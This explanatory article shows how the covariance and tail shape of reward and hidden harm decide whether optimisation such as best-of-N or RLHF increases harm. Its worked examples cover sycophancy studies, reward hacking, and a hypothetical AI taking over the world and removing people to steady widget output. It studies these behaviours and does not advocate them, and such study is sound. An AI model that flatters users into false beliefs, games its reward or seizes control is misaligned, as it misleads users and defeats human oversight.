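# How the joint distribution of reward and hidden harm decides whether optimisation drifts toward harm

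## What optimisation selects on and what the reward leaves out

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores what a system does, and optimisation is any procedure that makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers tune chatbots this way using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

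The reward rarely covers everything people want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the everyday examples of schools that measure test scores when they care about education and people who count steps when they care about health. Such a stand-in is called a proxy, and Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The adage is too imprecise to predict what happens to a harm that the reward omits. As a system gets better at earning reward, that harm may grow, stay the same or shrink, depending on how reward and harm vary together across the things the system could do.

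### Options, reward and hidden harm

An option is anything the optimiser can choose, such as an action, a plan, a reply, or a whole policy (a rule for acting in every situation). Each option has a reward R and a hidden harm H, which is the harm not counted in R. H can be an amount, or 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, fits this description. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers prompts that convey a false belief. The options are the possible replies, R is the reward model's score, and the harm is 1 if the reply endorses the belief. If the people whose comparisons of answers trained the reward model tended to like agreement, the model will tend to score it highly, and R includes no penalty for the falsehood.

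The base distribution gives the probability of each option before any optimisation for reward. For a chatbot, this is how often it would give each reply before reward training. In the two models below, optimisation changes these probabilities but adds no new options, so a reply with base probability zero stays at zero.

### Best-of-N and exponential reweighting

Best-of-N, the simpler model, draws N options independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest reward. N sets the optimisation strength, and N = 1 gives back the base distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting probabilities for the case where no two options have the same reward. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given option, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N then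 picks that option with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N, because the winner scores at or below a given level exactly when all N draws do.

Exponential reweighting multiplies each option's base probability by exp(βR), where R is the option's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. β sets the strength of the reweighting, and β = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an option's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

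The formula solves a training problem that developers pose. They want high average reward, but they also want the model to stay near its starting point, because the reward model is most reliable on the kind of output it learned from. So they subtract a penalty for moving away, usually the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is calculated by dividing each option's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results using the new probabilities. Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. Going from ten equally likely options to a single certain one gives a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.30 with natural logarithms.

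Training with this penalty maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a compact proof that exponential reweighting is the only solution. The objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the candidate distribution and the reweighted one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so no other candidate does as well. (Conventions differ. Beirami and colleagues write β for the size of the penalty, which makes their β the inverse of this one.)

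KL divergence also gives the two methods a common scale. For best-of-N, many papers had taken it to equal log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, which can be loose. With two equally likely replies, the true value never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas exponential reweighting also depends on their size. If the top reward rises from 10 to 1,000, best-of-N behaves exactly as before, while exponential reweighting puts nearly all its probability on that option even at a modest β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a single choice with no tied rewards, the two methods coincide exactly only if the rewards follow an exponential distribution running downward from a ceiling. For long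 outputs whose reward is a sum of local rewards, and with N growing exponentially in the length, the KL divergence between the two methods per unit of length shrinks to zero. So the choice between them often matters little for long text, but it can matter a good deal when a few rewards are enormous.

### Why harm moves only through reward

Both methods multiply an option's base probability by a factor that depends on the option only through its reward. (For best-of-N, this assumes random tie-breaking.) Optimisation may make options with a reward of 7, for example, rarer or more common, but the proportion of them that are harmful stays the same. The overall rate of harm can change only if the mix of reward levels changes, and Shapira and colleagues express the change in that rate as a covariance under the base distribution.

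Developers approximate the ideal solution with a family of methods called policy gradient, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their model, an update that favours one output also changes the probability of outputs with similar features. A harmful reply can therefore gain more than a harmless one with the same reward if it resembles the highest-scoring outputs. They also prove that training can stay near likely but mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time, so an actual run may end somewhere other than the exponential reweighting that ideal training produces.

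### Ten options, two of them harmful

A small example shows how the outcomes can differ. Ten equally likely options have rewards 1 to 10, and two of them are harmful, so a random pick is harmful 20% of the time. We compare three cases that differ only in which rewards the harmful options have: 9 and 10, 3 and 8, or 1 and 2.

| How the option is chosen | KL divergence from base | Harm at 9 and 10 | Harm at 3 and 8 | Harm at 1 and 2 |
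|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all ten | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| Exponential reweighting, β = 0.5 | 0.64 | 64% | 16% | 1% |
| At random from the best five | 0.69 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Best-of-5 | 0.80 | 67% | 16% | 0.03% |
| The single best | 2.30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rewards, the base rate of harm and the selection rules are the same in all three harm columns. Someone who knew all of these and saw the average reward rise still could not tell whether harm was heading for 100% or zero. The KL column does not help either, because it measures how far the choice has moved but not in which direction.

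Correlation is the natural first summary of how reward and harm are paired. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when options with above-average reward tend to have above-average harm. It is about 0.70 when the harmful options have rewards 9 and 10, zero when they have rewards 3 and 8, and −0.70 when they have rewards 1 and 2. In these three cases it agrees fairly well with the table. If the harmful options instead have rewards 1 and 10, the correlation is again zero and a random pick from the best five is again harmful 20% of the time, but the single best option is now certain to be harmful. Correlation misses this change because it averages over all the options, while strong optimisation depends on very few of them.

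The far ends of a distribution, its tails, can be light or heavy. A light tail shrinks at least exponentially fast, while a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), which is light, going from x = 10 to x = 20 cuts the chance by a factor of about 22,000. If the chance is 1/x², which is heavy, the same step cuts it only by a factor of four. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. A finite set of options cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but its rewards can follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that matters.

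### Drift toward harm, and proxies that merely stop working

Optimisation drifts toward harm when optimising for reward raises expected hidden harm above its level under the base distribution. In the table, harm at 9 and 10 produces drift at every strength above zero. The comparison needs a stated strength and method, because drift can be present at one strength and absent at another. With harm at 3 and 8, a random pick from the best three options is harmful a third of the time, well above the base rate, but a random pick from the best two is never harmful.

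A proxy can also fail more mildly, by ceasing to be useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the permitted KL divergence as a budget of optimisation effort, and note that beyond some budget the true performance can either plateau or degrade. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it does damage. In their clearest weak case, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the measure is the goal plus an exponentially distributed error. Past a certain threshold, the measure can keep rising while the expected goal stays exactly constant.

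Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign form, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scorers but the goal keeps improving. This happens, for instance, when goal and error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error. A vanishing correlation among the top scorers is therefore poor evidence of damage. The papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it when goal and measure become negatively correlated among the top scorers, while Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for a goal driven to its minimum.

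None of these categories matches drift toward harm exactly, because a goal combines benefits and harms, while H contains only the harms that the reward omits. Suppose again that the options with rewards of 9 and 10 are harmful, with harm measured in the same units as reward. If each does 2 points of harm, picking the highest-reward option instead of one at random raises expected harm from 0.4 to 2, but the net result (reward minus harm) improves from 5.1 to 8. If each does 20 points of harm, the net result falls from 1.5 to −10. Expected harm rises in both cases, but optimisation leaves people worse off overall only in the second.

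Conversely, a proxy can stop working without optimisation drifting toward harm. A reward model that overrates long answers may, past some point, select only for length. Quality then stops improving, but there is no drift toward harm if long answers are no more harmful than short ones.

### Russell's claim about omitted variables

Harm is the usual outcome in a well-known warning about optimisation. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the discussion site Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe a situation. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The claim feels obvious in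 cases such as a self-driving car whose only objective is to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no term for speed limits or passenger comfort.

The ten options show how heavily Russell's claim depends on the word "often". With harm at 9 and 10, full optimisation takes harm to its maximum, as Russell feared, but with harm at 1 and 2 it takes harm to its minimum, which is also an extreme value and a welcome one. The claim is a warning only if there is some reason to expect high reward and high harm to go together. A theorem that Neth examines gives one such reason for optimisers with limited resources.

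*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, raises a different doubt. It describes a widget-making AI whose possible policies range from a conventional method that yields 10 widgets, to an efficient one that yields 15, to taking over the world to make widgets. An AI whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over, but one whose goal is to make exactly 15 seems to have none, since an ordinary policy already delivers them. The variables its goal leaves out could therefore stay at ordinary values.

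The post then explains how this reassurance can fail. Suppose an AI's penalty is the squared distance of its output from 15, and chance events disturb production. The expected penalty is the squared distance of the average output from 15 plus the variance of the output. Ordinary work can bring the average to 15, but reducing the variance to almost nothing may require spare factories, control of suppliers and the removal of anyone who could interfere. A modest target can therefore still reward an extreme policy, though how far an AI would go depends on which options it has and how much each steadies production.

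Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature, in which optimising a flawed objective gave undesirable results, were benign. They take little comfort from this. Under the conditions of their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from great competence in pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one code change accepted, let alone cause a disaster. Harm can therefore be rare in the base distribution, or under weak optimisation, and still be severe among the options that only a very capable optimiser would find.

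## How weak optimisation follows the covariance of reward and harm

When optimisation is weak, every option keeps roughly its base probability, so the rare extreme options that only a very capable optimiser would find make little difference. The direction of drift depends instead on the covariance of reward and harm across the whole base distribution. To calculate it, multiply reward by harm for each option, average the products, and subtract the average reward times the average harm:

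Cov(H, R) = E[HR] − E[H] × E[R]

E stands for an average under the base distribution. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of reward and harm, so the correlation and covariance always have the same sign.

### The exact change under exponential reweighting

In exponential reweighting, rescaling the probabilities means dividing by E[exp(βR)], so expected harm afterwards is E[H exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)]. Now subtract the original expected harm, E[H], and put everything over the same denominator. The numerator becomes E[H exp(βR)] − E[H] × E[exp(βR)], which is itself a covariance:

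change in expected harm = Cov(H, exp(βR)) / E[exp(βR)]

Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded measure of behaviour and any β above zero. The denominator is always positive, so the drift has the same sign as the covariance of harm with exp(βR), which can differ from the sign of the covariance of harm with R. At large β, the exponential gives the highest rewards far more weight than the rest, and the drift can reverse.

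At small β, exp(βR) is close to 1 + βR. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, and the denominator is close to 1, which leaves a much simpler rule:

change in expected harm ≈ β × Cov(H, R)

The error is of order β². If the covariance is positive, expected harm exceeds its base level for every positive β up to some threshold, but the theorem does not give the threshold. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. As a rule of thumb, optimisation is weak when β times the standard deviation of the rewards is well below 1.

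We can test the approximation on the ten equally likely options from earlier, which have rewards 1 to 10. When the harmful options have rewards 9 and 10, the covariance is 0.8. At β = 0.05, the rule predicts that harm will rise from 20% to 24%, and the exact figure is 24.2%. At β = 0.5, which is no longer weak for these rewards, it predicts 60%, and the exact figure is 64%.

The rule is least useful when the covariance is zero, because it then predicts no change in harm. This happens when harm occurs at rewards 3 and 8, or at rewards 1 and 10. At β = 0.05 the prediction is nearly right, with harm moving from 20% to 19.95% in the first case and 20.3% in the second. By β = 0.5, harm has fallen to 16% in the first case and doubled to 40% in the second.

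Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that holds at every optimisation strength β. The slope of expected harm with respect to β equals the covariance of harm and reward under the distribution that optimisation has produced so far. The covariance under the base distribution gives only the starting slope. The covariance can shrink or change sign as β increases, so anyone tracking a long optimisation would have to keep recalculating it.

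### The same rule for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the rank of a reward takes the place of its size. Let U be an option's reward quantile (F in the earlier formula for best-of-N), the chance that a single draw scores no higher. A given draw wins if the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so best-of-N multiplies an option's base probability by N × U^(N−1). That factor averages exactly 1 when ties are impossible, and the same subtraction as before gives:

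change in expected harm = N × Cov(H, U^(N−1))

This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas actual training only approximates exponential reweighting. (In a short list such as the ten options, two draws can land on the same option, so the formula needs a small correction.)

At N = 2, the smallest possible step, the rate of harm changes by twice the covariance of harm with the reward quantile. That covariance can differ in sign from the covariance of harm with the reward itself. Suppose ten equally likely options have rewards 1 to 9 and 100, and the harmful ones have rewards 1, 2 and 100. Best-of-2 lowers the rate of harm from 30% to 23%, because two of the three harmful options rank at the bottom. Exponential reweighting with a small β of 0.001 raises it to 30.6%, because the reward of 100 dominates the average. When a few rewards are far larger than the rest, weak optimisation can therefore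 raise or lower harm, depending on the method.

### The reward gap, and why rare harm moves little at first

The covariance becomes easier to interpret when harm is a yes-or-no matter. Let p be the base rate of harm, and let the reward gap be the mean reward of harmful options minus the mean reward of harmless ones. E[HR] is then p times the mean reward of the harmful options. The overall mean reward is p times that same mean plus (1 − p) times the mean for harmless options. Substituting both into the definition of covariance gives p(1 − p) × gap, so for small β:

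change in the rate of harm ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The table applies this rule with β = 0.2 and a reward gap of 0.5.

| Base rate of harm | Rise in percentage points | Rise relative to the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10% |

Optimisation multiplies the existing odds of harm, so its effect on the probability of harm depends on how common harm already is. If all harmful options have the same reward and all harmless options have a reward 0.5 lower, then β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of harm by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. (In general, the multiplier is the average of exp(βR) among harmful options divided by its average among harmless ones.) If harm occurs once in a thousand replies, this adds about one case per ten thousand replies. The probability also changes little when harm is already very common, because there are few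 harmless options left to displace.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes will almost never endorse a falsehood before optimisation, so weak optimisation will barely increase such endorsements, even if the reward gap is positive.

A small rise in percentage points can still matter if the harm is severe. A failure that does 10 units of harm in 10% of cases and one that does 1,000 units in 0.1% of cases each contribute 1 unit of expected harm, and with the numbers above each contribution grows by roughly 0.1. But the rare failure is much harder to notice. For the rise to be twice its standard error, a tester would need more than 800,000 replies from each model, compared with around 9,000 for the common failure.

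Optimisation can also make rare harm much more frequent. Raising its rate from 0.1% to 10% means multiplying its odds by 111, which takes a β of about 9.4 with a constant reward gap of 0.5 and the same two-reward set-up. Most of the rise in percentage points comes late, so a low rate of harm after light optimisation is weak evidence that the rate will stay low under heavy optimisation.

### Why prompts can differ from their average

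For a chatbot, the formulas apply to each prompt separately. The reward gap may be negative for a well-known myth, which the reward model has learned to penalise, and positive for an obscure error. For small β, the overall change is β times the average of the per-prompt covariances.

The average reward gap across prompts can be negative even when optimisation increases sycophancy. Take two equally common prompts. On the first, 2% of replies endorse the user's false belief and the reward gap is −1. On the second, half of the replies do and the gap is +0.5. The average gap is −0.25. With β = 0.2, sycophancy falls by 0.4 percentage points on the first prompt and rises by 2.5 on the second, for an average rise of about 1 point. The second prompt has the larger effect, despite its smaller reward gap, because its replies are evenly split.

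Pooling replies from different prompts to calculate a single covariance is also a mistake. Suppose that on one prompt 80% of replies are harmful, with a reward of 5, while the harmless ones get 6. On another, 20% are harmful, with a reward of 1, while the harmless ones get 2. Harmful replies score 1 lower on both prompts, so reweighting the replies to each prompt by reward would make harm rarer on both. In the pooled data, however, harmful replies average 4.2 and harmless ones 2.8, so harmful replies appear to score 1.4 higher. This error is easy to make with a reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because that training determines only the differences between those answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave the model's predicted preferences unchanged. Shapira and colleagues therefore subtract each prompt's average score before making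 any comparisons.

### Reward gaps in real reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts built on factual quizzes such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

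For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting replies by instructing the same model to put factual accuracy first. They scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user disputed an answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

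They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of drift. They split the prompts into positive-gap and negative-gap groups and ran best-of-N on replies from a separate model, a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no reward training. They chose the best replies using the same reward model that they had used to measure the gaps. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the negative-gap ones.

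The formula for best-of-N is a theorem, but it does not guarantee that the gap is a usable forecast, so the experiment tested that. The researchers had measured the gap on replies that one model wrote to specification, and they applied it to ordinary replies from another. They had also averaged over all replies, whereas best-of-N depends increasingly on the top-scoring ones as N grows. The forecast held despite both differences, at least for large groups of prompts, but it could still be wrong for many individual prompts.

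The figure of 30 to 40% is how often these reward models score agreement above correction when half the replies are of each kind, a balance the researchers imposed. That is not enough to predict how far a chatbot would drift, which also depends on how often it agrees without being instructed to and on the size of the gap in scores. The two sets of instructions may also have produced replies with different tones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could arise because the reward models score encouraging or confident prose higher, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models, sometimes trained on private data, so the result may not apply to them.

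The researchers also found that the Llama model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory but is weak support for it, because the comparison covers only one pair of models and cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Since most prompts had a negative gap, the reward could explain an overall rise only if sycophancy shifted more on the positive-gap prompts than on the negative-gap ones.

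### Does training follow the rule?

Evidence from other training runs is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined optimisation against the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistakes, increased during reinforcement learning. The effects depended on the optimisation method, as expected when methods weight the top rewards differently.

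*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of their training. Training on human or AI preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its later score. These findings conflict with the common assumption that most sycophancy comes from preference training. They are compatible with the covariance formula, which describes the change from a starting distribution but not how sycophantic that distribution already was.

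One result from Yang and colleagues fits the formula less well. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that made replies more sycophantic when strengthened. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers lay further along this direction, on average, than the rejected ones. That looks like a positive reward gap, yet sycophancy usually did not rise. The direction may be too crude a measure of behaviour, or the pattern in the data may not hold on the benchmark prompts.

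A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects its replies to others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment whose result depended on this. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers and rewarded only correct ones. Each prompt also included a hint, which was an answer attributed to another person. In different runs, the hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers then measured how much a wrong hint swayed the model.

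When the training hints were correct at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect at the end of training was close to zero.

Following a wrong hint never earns a reward, so optimising each wrong-hint question separately could not make the habit more common. Averaged over all the training questions, however, following hints can earn more than ignoring them. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model is guessing. If hints are right half the time, following them earns 0.5 on average and any other answer earns about 0.17, a reward gap of +0.33. The gap is zero when hints are right 25% of the time, and −0.2 when they are right 10% of the time. A model that cannot do the sums cannot tell good hints from bad ones, so it plausibly learns to follow all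 of them. This accounts for most of the results. By this reasoning, though, models trained on hints that were right 10% of the time should have learned to avoid them, and the measured effect there still ended near zero.

To track such changes, Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and the factor by which an update multiplies each output's probability. The second accounts for changes in the trait of a given output. It is zero for a property of the text, such as sycophancy, because the same reply is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. If the factor is exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)], the equation reduces to the formula for exponential reweighting. Soubki and colleagues instead measured the factor by comparing the model before and after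 each update, which captures the spillover between prompts. In every condition, their estimate of the total change in sycophancy, averaged over three runs, came within 0.033 of the measured value.

This accuracy depends on a factor that nobody can measure until the update has happened. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast a training run. A developer can measure the reward gap in advance, but it forecasts reliably only if training reweights replies roughly according to their rewards.

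In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 features of a model's internal activity over 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally weakened. Most of this change ended after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The starting correlation indicated the early direction of change but would have been a poor guide to the rest of the run.

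### Correlated response in breeding

Animal breeders have long used a version of the same rule. In population genetics, *The Price equation program* (2018) traces the covariance form to work by Robertson in 1966 and Price in 1970. If individuals pass on a trait unchanged, the change in its average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness (reproductive success compared with the population average). Replacing reproductive success with reward, and an unselected trait with hidden harm, gives the formula for optimisation.

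Breeders cannot assume that offspring copy their parents, so their formula counts only the inherited part of each trait. When they select on trait x, the expected change per generation in another trait y, known as the correlated response, is:

correlated response in y = i × h_x × h_y × r × σ_y

Here i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average in x. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on, and h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities of x and y. The genetic correlation between the traits is r, and σ_y is the standard deviation of y. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* applies this formula to beef cattle.

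All the other terms are positive, so the genetic correlation alone sets the sign. The correlation that a farmer can observe among the animals may be misleading. *Lecture 6*, a set of lecture notes on selection for several traits, warns against predicting the response in y by multiplying the parents' advantage in y by its heritability. Suppose the chosen parents happen to exceed the average in y by 5 units, and the heritability of y is 0.3. The true response could be positive, negative or zero, even though this method predicts a gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. The parents' advantage in y may come from good feeding, which their calves do not inherit.

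American Holstein dairy cattle are a well-documented case. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Breeders were not trying to lower fertility, but they did not systematically select against the decline, since the United States had no genetic evaluation for pregnancy rate until 2003.

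Two lines of Holsteins at the University of Minnesota help separate the effect of selection from that of changes in feed or housing, which could also have caused the decline. Since 1964, the university had kept one line without any selection, under the same management as a line that it selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line, while both followed the national trend in the selected line. Few studies of reward training have such a clean control. Ma and colleagues also found genetic evidence of a trade-off. In the parts of the genome that selection had changed and that contained known fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rates, and this tendency was stronger there than across the genome as a whole.

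Even a weak correlation can produce such a decline. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate (the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period) and a genetic correlation of −0.18 with protein production. Suppose that protein production has a heritability of 0.25 and that breeders choose parents one standard deviation above average for it. The formula predicts that pregnancy rate will fall by about 0.018 standard deviations per generation. This would be hard to detect in one generation, but it accumulates as long as breeders keep selecting in the same direction.

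Breeders later added fertility and health to their selection goals, and *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that the daughter pregnancy rate has risen since 2000. Genetics explains only part of the recovery, because farmers also adopted better breeding programmes over the same years.

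## How harmful the highest-scoring options are

When optimisation is strong, the sign of the covariance or correlation between reward and harm can be a misleading guide to whether harm will rise or fall, because the highest-scoring options may be too rare to affect either measure much.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three options, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their acceptability, which is what people actually want, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, which would look excellent in most tests of a reward model, but the rare third option has both the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. Best-of-4 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84. From best-of-19 onward, the average is lower than for a random pick, and it keeps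 falling towards 0.4. Exponential reweighting shifts towards the third option much more slowly because the top two rewards differ by only 0.02, so β has to reach about 160 before the third option is as likely as the first.

### The conditional harm curve

The conditional harm curve, E[H | R = r], gives the average hidden harm of options at each level of reward. If each option is either harmful or harmless, the curve's height at r is the fraction of options with reward r that are harmful. Optimisation changes how often options at each reward level are chosen, but not the curve itself.

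For best-of-N, it is easiest to draw the curve against the reward quantile u. Let Q(u) be the average harm at quantile u. With the best-of-N weight from earlier, N × u^(N−1), this gives:

expected harm under best-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity for the true quality of the chosen answer. The identity also holds for harm. The table shows how quickly the weight moves to the top of the curve.

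| N | Weight on the top 10% by reward | Weight on the top 1% | Weight on the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of options. Exponential reweighting also averages the curve, but its weights depend on the size of the rewards.

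Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, expected quality under best-of-N changes direction no more often than the curve does. If the harm curve rises all the way, extra draws never reduce expected harm. If it dips and then rises, expected harm may also fall and then rise, but it cannot change direction more than once.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger result, which does not always hold. According to its theorem, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, for any bounded relation between true reward and proxy. As a counterexample, suppose the harmful options are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of reward, plus the top one in a million. A random pick is harmful about 10% of the time, best-of-100 is harmful 90% of the time, best-of-100,000 about 10% of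 the time, and best-of-10,000,000 almost always, so harm changes direction twice. The paper's four patterns (steady improvement, steady decline, improvement then decline, and decline then improvement) are the simple cases, and a more irregular curve can produce others.

### When the curve is a straight line

In one important case, the correlation remains a good guide however strong the optimisation. Suppose reward and harm follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the conditional harm curve is the straight line E[H | R = r] = ρr. The expected harm of the winner is then ρ times its expected reward:

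rise in expected harm = ρ × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The expected highest reward is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With ρ = 0.3, expected harm therefore rises by about 0.46, 0.75 and 0.97 standard deviations. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less than the one before. Exponential reweighting shifts the average reward by β standard deviations and the average harm by ρβ, so the drift in harm never changes sign under this method either.

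A modest increase in average harm can make severe harm much more common. At N = 1,000, the highest-scoring option has about an 8% chance of being among the most harmful 1% of options, compared with 1% for an option chosen at random.

### How a rare, variable kind of harm can take over

The correlation between reward and harm can be a poor guide to the highest-scoring options when the curve of expected harm against reward bends. Suppose 1% of options are harmful, and their rewards follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2. The other 99% are harmless, and their rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful options score worse on average, and the correlation between reward and harm is about −0.05. But their rewards also vary more, so harmful options make up well over 1% of the options at very high rewards, despite their lower average.

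| Reward | Harmful fraction at that reward | Share of all options scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.003% |

To get these figures, multiply the base odds of harm by the ratio of the two bell curves at reward r:

odds of harm at reward r = (1/99) × (1/2) × exp[(3r² − r − 0.25)/8]

The 1/2 appears because the wider bell curve is half as tall. In the exponent, the difference in spread produces the term 3r², while the difference in means produces only −r and the constant. The squared term outweighs the others once r is large. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed scores, which they sum up as "scale beats shift". The squared term also raises the curve at very low rewards, where 17% of options are harmful at a reward of −3. This is why harmful options have a low average reward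 even though they dominate the highest scores.

Exponential reweighting multiplies the odds of harm by the average of exp(βR) in the harmful group divided by its average in the harmless group. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average is exp(mβ + s²β²/2), so the ratio here is exp(1.5β² − 0.5β). This is below 1 until β = 1/3 and above 1 after that. The probability of harm therefore falls at first, as the negative covariance predicts, but only from 1% to 0.96%. It returns to 1% at β = 1/3, then reaches 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 2 and 99.9% at β = 3.

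Best-of-N follows the same pattern more slowly. The chance of a harmful winner is 0.8% at N = 2, 1.7% at N = 10, 7% at N = 100 and 27% at N = 1,000. The winner becomes more likely to be harmful than not when N is a little over 3,000.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the general case for correct and incorrect answers with normally distributed rewards. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random incorrect one, which here means that correct answers have the higher mean. With enough draws, the highest-scoring answer comes from the group with the larger spread, whatever the means. If incorrect answers have a lower mean and a larger spread, accuracy improves at first and eventually collapses.

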